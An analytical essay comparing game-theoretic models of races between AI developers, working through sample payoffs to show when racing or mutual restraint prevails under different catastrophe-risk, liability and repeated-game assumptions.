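*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) makes the opposite assumption about who bears the risk. In its main model, a developer that ignores safety may suffer a setback that destroys its own winnings but does not harm its rival. The players, which may be businesses, nations or regions, compete over multiple rounds and earn a small amount in each. The first to finish wins a large prize, and players that finish together share it.

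Safe development costs money and is slower. Let v be the speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one, and q the chance that a developer that always ignores safety loses everything. In a short race, the final prize is so large that the earnings along the way hardly matter. With the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe developer needs as the unit, the approximate payoffs per round are

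T = (1 − q)v, R = 0.5, P = (1 − q)v/2, S = 0.

A developer that ignores safety while its rival does not takes the whole prize unless it suffers the setback. If both make the same choice, they share the prize. When both ignore safety, each may lose its share, but they reach the prize in fewer rounds. Han and colleagues measure payoffs per round, so a prize reached sooner is worth more.

Mutual unsafe development is worse for the developers than mutual safety when q exceeds 1 − 1/v. If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast (v = 1.5), this threshold is 33 percent.

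To predict what developers will do, Han and colleagues simulate a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better. Unsafe development then spreads when q is below 1 − 1/(3v), or 78 percent at the same speed. At that threshold, a developer does equally well by being safe or unsafe if its rival is equally likely to be either. When q is between 33 and 78 percent, which Han and colleagues call the "dilemma zone", developers drift toward an outcome that is bad for all of them.

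The dilemma zone is wider than the range of q in which the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A prisoner's dilemma requires racing alone to beat mutual restraint, which happens only while q is below 1 − 1/(2v), or 67 percent here. The payoffs give four ranges of q.

| Chance of losing everything (v = 1.5) | Game | What spreads | Better for the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Deadlock | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
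| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe development | Safe development |
| 67% to 78% | Stag hunt | Unsafe development | Safe development |
| Above 78% | Stag hunt | Safe development | Safe development |

Reliable assurance that rivals were being careful could therefore be enough between 67 and 78 percent, but not between 33 and 67 percent.

These are very high risks for a company to take with its own survival. A company that put its chance of ruin at 10 percent would be in deadlock. Han and colleagues would advise against restraining it, because they place such cases in an "innovation zone" where speed benefits the average developer. Their measure of benefit does not include the public.

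The result also depends on how the payoffs are counted. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a similar race, with payoffs in each round of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Each round is a deadlock, because two unsafe players both avoid the cost of safety and so earn more than two safe players. Over the whole race, two safe players expect to earn 59 in total, while two unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both therefore do worse by playing unsafe once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent. This threshold is much lower than 33 percent partly because two unsafe players get no bonus here for reaching the prize sooner.

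Han and colleagues also found that sharing the setback among the participants in a short race leaves the results unchanged. Adding developers widens the dilemma zone and eventually removes the range in which safe development spreads, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, which then wins. In a long race, where earnings along the way matter more than the final prize, the problem can reverse, so that for some combinations of risk and detection, developers settle on safety even though they would earn more on average by ignoring it.

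Developers also differ in how much they influence one another. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated the same race on networks where a few developers have many connections and most have few. Unsafe development became much less common in almost all the conditions they tried. But their simulated populations had at least 100 members, so the finding may not apply to the handful of companies at the frontier.

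### From countries to companies

For companies, the most important differences between these models concern who pays for a catastrophe and whether developers earn anything before the race ends.

| Model | Players | Who loses in a catastrophe | Earnings before the finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Unspecified teams | Every team loses everything | None |
| Abraham and colleagues | Two countries | Both bear the same cost, with no upper limit | None in the single-decision version |
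| Han and colleagues | Businesses, nations or regions | The unsafe developer, in the main version | A small amount each round |

A government that cares about its citizens may count a catastrophe as a loss far greater than anything it could gain from AGI, while a company that cares only about profit can lose no more than its own value. Suppose that racing by either player brings a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe, and that a country would count the catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 in the units of the two-country model. The expected loss, c, is then 50, far above the 12 the country could gain by racing, so two such countries would be in a stag hunt.

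Now suppose that two companies are in the same position, with the same A, B and x, and that the catastrophe would wipe them both out. The 5 percent risk puts T, P and S each 5 percent below their values in a race without danger. T becomes 77.9, P becomes 66.5 and S becomes 55.1, while R stays at 70. The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, although the danger is the same. The dilemma would end only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded about 15 percent. If the executives also cared about their own lives, or anyone else's, a lower chance would be enough to end it.

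This limit on a company's losses is an argument for making racers liable for the risks they create. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe costs every player the same amount, whoever causes it. That cost cancels out of each player's decision, so even an existential catastrophe does not deter racing. In the two-country model, the shared cost cancels out only when the rival is already racing, because a country can still prevent the catastrophe if its rival holds back. In *Strategic Preemption*, a large enough private liability, which falls on the player responsible, does deter racing. A company can't pay damages larger than its value after a catastrophe, so liability on this scale would probably have to be charged in advance, for example through compulsory insurance.

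Companies also earn money from customers during the race, which can change the game in either direction. If better models bring each racing company an extra 8 in profit, then under the original payoffs with a cost of 5, T rises to 85 and P to 73, while R stays at 70 and S at 53. The game becomes deadlock because P now exceeds R. A negative c may be implausible for society, but a company whose extra profits outweigh its share of the danger is in the same position as if c were negative.

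If racing instead costs each company 8 more in chips and staff than it brings in, T falls to 69 and P to 57, and the game is a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues leave this expense out because the countries in their model accelerate by moving existing resources. A company that must raise new money to race has a stronger reason to want a joint slowdown and gains less by breaking one.

A contract can also reduce what a company loses when a rival wins. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", under which firms promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gives away half its profits to causes that all the firms value as highly as their own profits, enmity is effectively halved. In the earlier example, the leader that is 0.1 ahead would then raise its safety level from 0.25 to 0.5. Firms often benefit from signing if the clause takes effect only once all of them have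 signed. But they must also trust the winner to pay, and a company that rich might be able to obstruct the courts. The proposal therefore still needs a binding agreement, which is unavailable according to premise 4.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a second RAND paper, models the United States and China in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Root finds that powerful new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike make matters worse, while accumulating existential risk could create conditions for cooperation. An American company that sabotaged a domestic rival could face prosecution, so these companies already have external enforcement against this kind of defection, but not against racing.

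The recent paper *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Meanwhile, safety research and institutions improve at a fixed rate. If AI capabilities get ahead of safety, the firms risk a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. When the firms are equally advanced, both pause if capabilities are only slightly ahead of safety, but race if the gap is large. This is plausibly because a larger gap takes a longer pause to close. The firms can still end up racing even when safety improves almost as fast as they can develop AI.

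*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also differs from Armstrong and colleagues on secrecy. It reports that a slower pace is harder to sustain when the two firms can hide their capabilities. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is safer when teams don't know their rivals' capabilities, because each team chooses its precautions once and can't see a close rival that would lead it to cut them. In the 2026 model, firms can keep changing speed, so a firm that is willing to pause only while its rival does needs to know whether the rival has started again.

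## How much one developer's racing adds to shared catastrophe risk

Whether racing is a dominant strategy depends on marginal risk, the danger that one developer's racing adds given what the others do, rather than on the total danger. A developer might believe that the race has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone and still find racing its best choice, if it also believes that its own racing doesn't change that chance.

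The two-country model assumes that a single racer creates the whole expected cost c. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their model's limitations.

### Three ways to count the danger

The sample values used earlier were 100 for coming first, 40 for coming second, and a 30 percent chance that a developer that holds back beats one that races. With these values, and leaving danger aside, racing is worth 12 more than holding back, whatever the rival does. How danger changes that advantage depends on who creates the danger.

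- All-or-nothing danger: one racer creates the whole of c, and a second adds nothing.
- Additive danger: each racer adds c, so mutual racing costs each developer 2c.
- Winner-only danger: the cost c arises only if the developer that finishes first was racing.

The all-or-nothing row below uses the RAND formulas with these sample values. The other two rows use versions of the formulas changed to fit the other two assumptions, and do not come from the RAND paper.

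| Danger | T, R, P, S with c = 5 | T, R, P, S with c = 20 | Prisoner's dilemma if | Restraint dominant if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 77, 70, 65, 53 | 62, 70, 50, 38 | c is below 12 | never |
| Additive | 77, 70, 60, 53 | 62, 70, 30, 38 | c is below 12 | c is above 12 |
| Winner-only | 78.5, 70, 65, 54.5 | 68, 70, 50, 44 | c is below about 17 | c is above 40 |

When c is 5, every row is a prisoner's dilemma, but when c is 20, the rows differ. With additive danger, a developer whose rival holds back gets 70 by holding back and 62 by racing. If the rival races, it gets 38 by holding back and 30 by racing. Restraint is therefore dominant, so the developers need no treaty, inspections or fines. With all-or-nothing danger, the same c gives a stag hunt, so each developer would still need some assurance that the other will hold back.

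Winner-only danger also produces a stag hunt at this level, for a slightly different reason. A lone racer loses to its careful rival 30 percent of the time, and no harm follows when it does, so it creates only 70 percent of c. A second racer adds the other 30 percent. When c is 20, the first racer adds 14 and the second adds 6, and only the 14 outweighs the gain of 12.

Danger could also grow faster than the number of racers, for instance if two close rivals leave each other no time for testing. Suppose a lone racer causes a loss of 10 and two racers cause a loss of 25. T is then 72, R is 70, S is 48 and P is 45, which makes this a game of chicken.

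The right assumption probably depends on the kind of catastrophe. A terrorist who wants an AI's help with a biological weapon needs only one poorly guarded model, so a second adds little risk. If each developer's best system has an independent 5 percent chance of escaping control, two such systems make the chance of at least one escape 9.75 percent, which is nearly additive. The assumption that only the winner's system is dangerous fits the idea that the first superintelligence will be strong enough to prevent any other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, which models two states, makes this assumption, but its limitations section notes that the loser might carry on and build its own system. The danger would then be closer to additive.

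### "If we don't, someone else will"

Defenders of racing often say that a developer who stepped aside would achieve nothing because a rival would take its place. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this objection to their own case for restraint. According to the objection, if a rival is already racing, most of the danger exists anyway, so joining in adds only a little to it and makes the rival's dominance much less likely.

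In the examples above, a developer that joins a race adds nothing if the danger is all-or-nothing, 0.3c if it is winner-only, and all of c if it is additive. The saying is therefore literally true only of all-or-nothing danger. It also meets only one of the two conditions for dominance, because it explains why a developer would join a race (P > S) but not why it would start one while its rivals were holding back (T > R), unless it was sure that one of them was about to start anyway.

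The number of rivals also matters if the danger is all-or-nothing. Suppose a developer has five rivals, each with an independent 80 percent chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is about 33 percent, so the developer expects its own racing to add about a third of c. If the danger were additive, its racing would add the whole of c regardless of the number of rivals.

*The Manhattan Trap* illustrates the argument for states with a numerical example. In it, the United States believes it would have a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it built one, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if it doesn't. It considers these two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would choose not to build if an agreement with China reduced the 20 percent chance to below 10 percent.

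Few companies would consider losing to a competitor as bad as human extinction. Suppose a company considers defeat one fifth as bad as a catastrophe, and thinks that it and its rival would each have a 10 percent chance of causing one. If the company steps aside and the rival builds the system, the company's expected loss is 28 percent of a catastrophe (10, plus a fifth of the remaining 90). If there is a 20 percent chance that the rival builds, the expected loss is 5.6 percent from stepping aside and 10 percent from building, so the company steps aside. It builds only if it thinks the rival is more than about 36 percent likely to build. The profits from winning, which this calculation leaves out, would lower that threshold. A company with five or six capable rivals could also easily believe that the chance of at least one of them building is far above 36 percent.

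### How one developer could raise or lower the danger

None of these models uses a measured value for marginal risk. Abraham and colleagues leave c unknown. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* comes closest to an estimate, assigning a 15 percent chance of catastrophe to a state that races and wins. That figure comes from expert surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of more than 2,700 researchers gave outcomes this severe at least a 10 percent chance. The surveys cover AI as a whole, but in the model all of the 15 percent comes from racing, because a state that pauses and still wins never causes a catastrophe. If careful development carried a 10 percent risk of its own, racing would add only 5 percentage points.

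A single developer's haste might make a catastrophe more likely in at least four ways, though the effect hasn't been measured. For each, there is also a claim that a careful developer at the frontier makes things safer.

**Less testing of its own models.** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its systems stay within the range of capability it knows how to handle. Tests show the developer when a system is about to leave that range, but even many tests are of little use if the developer feels unable to stop.

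The reply is that a careful developer that races might win in place of a careless one. Suppose the careless rival has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster if it wins. If the careful developer holds back, it wins 30 percent of the time and has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster when it does. If it races, it wins half the time, but its risk rises to 10 percent. The overall chance of disaster is 15.5 percent if it holds back and 15 percent if it races, so racing helps slightly. But if the extra competition makes the rival hurry and raises the rival's risk to just 22 percent, the overall chance is 16 percent and racing does harm. It is hard to see how the careful developer could know whether its racing was having this effect.

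**Pressure on rivals' schedules.** A developer that races gives its rivals a reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that it may also convince them, wrongly, that mutual restraint was never possible. Influence over a rival can make restraint the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is dominant if the two choose independently. In the example with c = 5, if the rival copies the developer's choice nine times out of ten, a developer that moves first expects 68.3 from restraint and 66.2 from racing.

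A developer's influence on its rivals could also reduce the shared risk. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic must reach the frontier to have leverage over the industry's safety standards. A company could both raise its rivals' standards and shorten their schedules, so evidence of one effect doesn't rule out the other.

**An earlier arrival date.** If development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long with each generation of models before the next replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that less safety work gets done before any given level of capability arrives. *Strategic Preemption* gives the chance that AGI is safe as 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how quickly that research makes progress. If λ is 0.5 per year, three years of research leave a 22 percent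 chance of disaster. If AGI arrives six months sooner, the chance is 29 percent.

How far one developer can move the date of AGI depends on its position in the race. A leader that is six months ahead can delay AGI by roughly six months if it stops and the others carry on as before. A developer in third place that stops may not delay AGI at all, except by easing the pressure on the leaders. The leader therefore adds most of the risk that comes from AGI arriving sooner, and it is also the developer best able to accept a delay.

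One counterargument is that slower development may also slow safety work, because safety researchers may need advanced systems to study and eventually to do some of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this has some force for alignment, but alignment addresses only one of the five catastrophic risks they describe. The others are misuse of an obedient AI by whoever controls it, a preventive war, a cascade of social disruptions, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems. Those risks call for laws, agreements and new institutions, which take time to establish however capable the models are.

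Rivals can obtain a careful developer's advances by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the highest level would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. A careful developer that advances the frontier may therefore give a careless rival a system that the rival could not have built alone.

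Safety techniques can spread too, and a careful developer may publish them. But they probably spread less evenly than capability techniques, because a rival in a hurry wants whatever makes its model more capable and has a reason to leave out anything that slows it down.

### When the danger is large enough to end the dilemma

Several authors accept that racing is tempting but argue that mutual restraint is stable if the possible catastrophe is grave enough. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman start from a premise held by people who want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that only a very sudden leap in capability could do that, because rivals would have time to catch up with or attack a slower project. But a sudden leap also leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. A system that could defeat every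 army would be a mortal threat to its owner if it escaped control, so on these premises the danger to the winning state grows with the advantage it stands to gain.

Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 2 for a lone racer and 0 for a state that holds back alone. (The last two are swapped in the printed table, which would make restraint the dominant strategy and contradict the text.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. The threshold is low because mutual restraint is worth far more than any other outcome, and this is why they think inspections could be enough even if they were far from perfect.

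Katzke and Futerman list three dangers of a race: war between great powers, loss of control, and the concentration of power in whoever controls the system. Loss of control is the only one that a company shares fully. A company doesn't need to fear a missile strike from its competitor, although a foreign state might attack its data centers. Concentrated power threatens the public more than the company that would hold it.

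Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a weaker result than their argument allows. They lower P, the payoff for mutual racing, from 2 to 1 to reflect the dangers of a race. They also lower T, the payoff for racing alone, from 4 to 3, but only because coming first may not bring lasting dominance. Many of the dangers they describe would also exist if only one side raced. Lowering T by another unit to reflect those dangers would make it 2, below the 3 for mutual restraint, and the game would clearly be a stag hunt. This second reduction is justified only if a lone racer is about as dangerous as two.

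*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* shows most clearly how bad a catastrophe has to be. Each of two states either races or pauses to maximize safety, and a state that pauses can still win. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both states C, which can be much larger than 1. The result also depends on how far ahead one state is, how much winning matters, and how uncertain the technology is. There are four possible outcomes:

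- In "Safe Harmony", both states pause.
- In "Trust", each pauses if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt.
- In "Preemption", both race. This includes the prisoner's dilemma.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races.

The paper's threshold formulas can be applied to two equally advanced states competing for a winner-takes-all prize with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1 in the model's units). A lone racer wins about 82 percent of the time, so it creates a 12.3 percent chance of catastrophe. A second racer raises this to 15 percent. The first racer therefore adds most of the risk, which puts the model close to the all-or-nothing case. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma if C is below about 1.6 and in a stag hunt if it is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting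 safety then does less to secure victory.

If C is 2, two equal states are in a stag hunt. But if one of them has a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by cutting safety, the leader pauses while the other races. The leader still wins about 62 percent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is 5.7 percent, compared with 15 percent if both had raced. This formalizes the claim that a careful developer at the frontier lowers the risk. However, the leader lowers the risk by pausing while it is ahead, so the result is not an argument for a company to race in order to become the careful leader.

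### When players race toward a ruin they share

*Strategic Preemption* reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, the cost of a shared catastrophe cancels out of each player's decision. One of the two players deploys AGI first, and the other gets nothing or only a small share of the prize.

Suppose the prize is worth 40, AGI has an 80 percent chance of working, ruin means a loss of 200 for each player, and deployment costs 10. The player that deploys first expects 32 from the prize, minus 40 for the 20 percent risk of ruin and 10 for the investment, for a total of −18. The player that waits gets no prize and still bears the risk of ruin, so it expects −40. Each player therefore wants to deploy first, even though it expects a loss. If ruin meant a loss of 2,000 instead, deploying first would be worth −378 and waiting −400, so deploying first would still be better by 22.

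The paper calls this range of prizes, in which players deploy at an expected loss, the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from 12.5, above which deploying first beats waiting, to 62.5, above which deploying yields an expected gain. If the loss from ruin doubles to 400, the upper limit rises to 112.5 and the lower one does not change, so a worse catastrophe widens the range.

The result depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy, so a player chooses only between going first and letting its rival go first. If neither deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −18. The players may well be in a stag hunt, and the suicide region shows how they behave once each is convinced that the other will not hold back. By its own account, the paper studies a race already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues study the decision to start one. The two results are compatible but suggest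 different remedies. Knowing how grave the danger is may be enough to keep developers from starting a race, but once it has started, that knowledge doesn't help unless they can also stop together.

The result also depends on the model's assumption that marginal risk is zero, meaning that the rival's AGI is just as likely to fail whether or not the first player steps aside. If the rival, freed from pressure, took longer and raised its chance of success from 80 percent to more than 91 percent, the first player would do better to wait.

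The size of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability still matters a little, because a failed AGI earns its developer nothing. If the chance of success were 40 percent rather than 80, the prize would have to exceed 25, not 12.5, to make deploying first worthwhile. According to the paper, "warning shots", meaning disasters short of an existential one, would not slow the race. That seems too strong, since an accident that convinced developers their own systems were likely to fail would raise the prize needed to justify deploying first.

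### Why a company may discount a catastrophe

If a halt by everyone is worth 0, racing alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD, where p is the chance of catastrophe, W is the value of winning and D is the harm from the catastrophe. A developer should prefer the halt if p is greater than W/(W + D). For example, a developer who thinks extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good should prefer the halt if the risk exceeds 10 percent.

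Shareholders who expect victory to make their company ten times as valuable stand to gain nine times its present value, while limited liability means they can lose that value only once. They would prefer the halt only if the risk exceeded 90 percent. The effect is just as strong on the scale used in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*. If losing the race would bankrupt a company anyway, a catastrophe adds nothing to its losses, so C is zero. Two evenly matched companies in this position would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

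Companies may also underestimate p. Suppose the true risk is 10 percent, and five developers estimate it at 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 percent. Their average is right, but if each races only when its estimate is below 5 percent, the developer with the 2 percent estimate will race. If the danger is all-or-nothing, that is enough to create the full risk. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one makes a serious underestimate. Nick Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the "unilateralist's curse".

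A developer can take the danger seriously and still race if it believes it is safer than its rivals. In *Strategic Preemption*, this belief adds a "saviour premium" to the value of deploying first, equal to the loss from ruin multiplied by the difference between the developer's chance of success and its rival's. In the example above, suppose a developer gives itself an 80 percent chance and its rival 70 percent. The premium is then 20, which raises the value of deploying first from 22 to 42. If the loss from ruin is 2,000 instead of 200, the premium is 200. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters again, but a larger one now encourages racing, most strongly for the developer that fears AI most.

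The paper names Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as people who have justified their companies' speed in this way. One of them may be right that his company is safer than the other two, but they cannot all be right. If the companies are equally safe, the premium does not exist, but believing in it still leads each of them to deploy sooner.

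## Whether restraint can hold without outside enforcement

Tucker's prisoners choose once, but frontier developers release several models a year, watch what their rivals release, and can change their plans. If one developer races while the others hold back, they may punish it later, and the prospect of punishment may deter it even without a regulator. If that works, premise 4 is false, because developers could face a prisoner's dilemma in every round and still hold back for years.

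### The threat of a permanent race

Suppose two developers play the game in the payoff table repeatedly, with no fixed end, and each can earn 77, 70, 65 or 53 per round. Both follow the grim trigger strategy, which means holding back until the other races and then racing forever. A developer that keeps holding back earns 70 every round. If it races first, it earns 77 once and 65 in every later round, so it gains 7 now and loses 5 in each round after that.

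Whether this is a good trade depends on how much the developer cares about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, which is the present value of one unit of payoff that arrives a round later. Permanent restraint is worth R/(1 − δ), and breaking ranks is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the threshold is 7/12, or about 0.58. If δ is 0.9, restraint is worth 700 and breaking ranks is worth 662. If δ is 0.5, restraint is worth 140 and breaking ranks is worth 142, so the developer races. The payoff S doesn't appear in the condition because a developer considering breaking ranks wouldn't be the one left behind.

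The threat is credible, since a developer that expects its rival to race forever does best by racing too. But under the grim trigger, a false alarm would start a race that never ends. A milder threat can be enough. The developers could punish a breach with two rounds of mutual racing and then return to restraint. If δ is 0.9, those two rounds lower the violator's payoff by 8.55 in present value, more than the 7 it gains from the breach.

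This is an example of the folk theorem, which is roughly that patient enough players can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Mutual restraint is one such outcome, but permanent mutual racing is also an equilibrium. The theorem therefore shows that restraint is possible, but it takes experiments to show how often people achieve it.

The theorem also requires that nobody knows which round is the last. Abraham and colleagues explain that players who know this will both race in the last round, because nothing follows it. A threat to race in the last round then can't deter anyone in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

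Even with no known last round, restraint can fail if the game is likely to end soon. If each round has a 40 percent chance of being the last, the next round's payoff arrives only 60 percent of the time. This lowers a discount factor of 0.9 to an effective 0.54, which is below the 0.58 needed for restraint, so both developers race. With a discount factor of 0.9, restraint can hold only if the chance of the game ending each round is at most 35 percent.

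For a company, a round is roughly the time it takes to notice a rival's breach and respond. If a company values next year's profits at 80 percent of this year's, its discount factor per round is 0.64 when a round lasts two years, and restraint can hold, but the factor drops to 0.51 when a round lasts three years, and restraint fails.

### When AGI ends the game

The table describes a race to AGI, which can be won only once, so it is odd to treat its payoffs as recurring every round. Abraham and colleagues address this in a second version of their two-country model. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p and play continues. Otherwise it arrives, the countries get the payoffs of the single-decision game, and play stops. In every round without AGI, each country earns an interim return from ordinary progress. This return is C if both hold back, D if both race, and F for a country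 that races alone.

Suppose both countries follow the grim trigger. After some rearrangement, the condition for restraint to hold is

c + (C − D)p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is what a country loses by abandoning restraint. A breach starts a race that lasts until AGI arrives, which brings the extra danger c and replaces C with D in all the rounds until then. The right side is what the country gains. It has a head start if AGI arrives in the round of the breach, and otherwise it earns one round of interim returns as the only racer.

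With the sample values used earlier, the head start is worth 12 and c is 5. If the interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below 5/12, or about 42 percent. This is equivalent to the earlier 7/12 threshold, because the chance that AGI does not arrive in a round acts as the discount factor.

Companies also compete for customers. Suppose the chance of AGI is 20 percent per round and each company earns 10 per round if both hold back. A company that races alone earns 14 because it takes customers from the other. Whether restraint holds then depends on what the companies earn when both race.

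| Earnings per round when both race (D) | Cost of breaking ranks | Gain from breaking ranks | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 6.4 | holds |
| 10 | 5 | 5.6 | fails |
| 11 | 1 | 4.8 | fails |

If AGI is far enough away, the interim returns outweigh everything else, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that lasting cooperation is possible if C is greater than D. For companies, this means a joint slowdown has to earn more profit each quarter than a race would. As in the single-decision game, that depends on whether revenue from the extra customers gained by racing would cover the cost of the extra chips.

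The model keeps the chance of AGI the same in every round, and Abraham and colleagues suggest letting it change in future work. A rising chance would make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose interim returns are equal and both developers know in which round the chance will rise above 42 percent and stay there. They then know they will race from that round on. Since the race will happen anyway, the threat of it can't deter either developer in the round before, so restraint fails in that round and then in every earlier one. Developers that don't know when the chance will pass 42 percent could still deter each other for a while.

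### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

The repeated games above allow only two speeds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that keep adjusting their speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Safety improves at a fixed rate, g, between 0 and 1, which sets how fast a safety threshold rises. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) may grow with the distance.

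Alpha (α) is the rate at which a firm's own progress in capability raises its profit, and beta (β) is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit. Alpha is larger than beta, so both firms earn more when they advance together. If α is 2 and β is 1, a firm that advances its capability by 0.1 raises its profit by about 22 percent. The same advance by its rival lowers the firm's profit by about 10 percent. If both advance by 0.1, each firm's profit rises by about 11 percent.

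The danger may increase during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard rate that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much to the firms as the actual race. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, the effective hazard equals that rate.

Instead of racing, both firms can pace, advancing at speed g, exactly along the threshold. Whether racing or pacing is an equilibrium depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs.

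- **(1 − g)(α − β)** is the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the effective hazard is below this cutoff, the growth is worth the danger and both prefer the race.
- **(1 − g)α** is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing from full speed to g on its own. If the effective hazard is above this cutoff, a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never will.

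If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | Both firms earn more by racing together |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Pacing together pays more, but slowing down against a rival that always races does not |
| Above 1 | Pacing only | Slowing down pays even against a rival that always races |

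These results apply to firms that respond only to the current state of the race. If firms can also respond to past conduct, a grim trigger sustains permanent pacing whenever both firms prefer pacing to racing, provided the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff.

None of the three ranges is a prisoner's dilemma. Below the lower cutoff, the firms are in something like deadlock, and between the cutoffs they are in something like a stag hunt. Each firm sees at once when its rival speeds up and can respond before the rival gets far ahead, so the temptation payoff T largely disappears. Under these assumptions, two firms that both want restraint can keep to it without a regulator, though they may need help reaching it. Two firms below the lower cutoff don't want restraint, so a regulator would have to impose it.

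But the cutoffs are high. With α at 2 and β at 1, a joint race multiplies each firm's profit by about 2.7 in one unit of time. Over that period, a hazard of 0.5 means a 39 percent chance of disaster, and a hazard of 1 means a 63 percent chance. Firms that faced a 30 percent chance would race, because they count only their own lost profits. Faster safety progress would make pacing easier to sustain. If g were 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to chances of about 10 and 18 percent.

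Between the cutoffs, a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9 and the firms discount the future at a rate of 3. For two equal firms at the threshold, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit and racing is worth 0.345, so both prefer pacing. If one firm is slightly ahead and expects its rival to race whatever happens, however, it races immediately, because that is worth 0.3448 to it, slightly more than the 0.3396 from pacing until the rival catches up and then racing.

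Pacing is also hard for a leader, which has to wait near the threshold while the other firm catches up at full speed. A company that has spent years building a lead might refuse, even if waiting is the best strategy in the model.

Even firms that watch each other perfectly may stop later than they would like. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can stop only once, for good. In one of its examples, with sample values from its charts, progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.3 by improving the product, and a further 0.5 by taking market share from an equal rival. Neither firm gains market share if both advance together, so two firms acting as one would stop when the hazard reached 0.3. Competing firms each also count the market share they could take, so they may continue until the hazard reaches 0.8.

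*Cooperating against Catastrophe* has important limitations as a guide to the AI industry. It models only two firms. Its argument could still hold with more firms if they can all see each other clearly, but each additional firm might not want restraint or might not trust the others. The paper also assumes that both firms know the hazard. Real developers disagree about it, and the less worried one can set off a race, as in the two-country model.

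The third limitation is that the safety threshold in the model rises at the same speed whether the firms race or pace. But AI companies do much of the alignment research, and racing usually means doing less of it. A race would therefore slow the threshold's rise, which might make pacing more attractive to firms that understood this. It would also make a race more dangerous once it had begun.

### Hidden models and slow detection

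A company can use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and its rivals may not know how capable it is during that time. In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed lag, L, until it deploys the model. A firm that abandons restraint can therefore race for that long before its releases reveal it. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival starts racing too, but can't catch up because both are now at full speed.

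Pacing still fails below the lower cutoff, and above the upper one it can hold however long the lag is. Between them, it holds only if the lag is short enough. With the sample values above, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time for a constant hazard of 0.9, and 0.20 for a hazard of 0.7. If a year of joint racing would multiply profits by 2.7, these lags are about seven months and ten weeks, respectively. More patient firms could tolerate longer lags. Halving the discount rate raises the limit from 0.61 to about 1.4.

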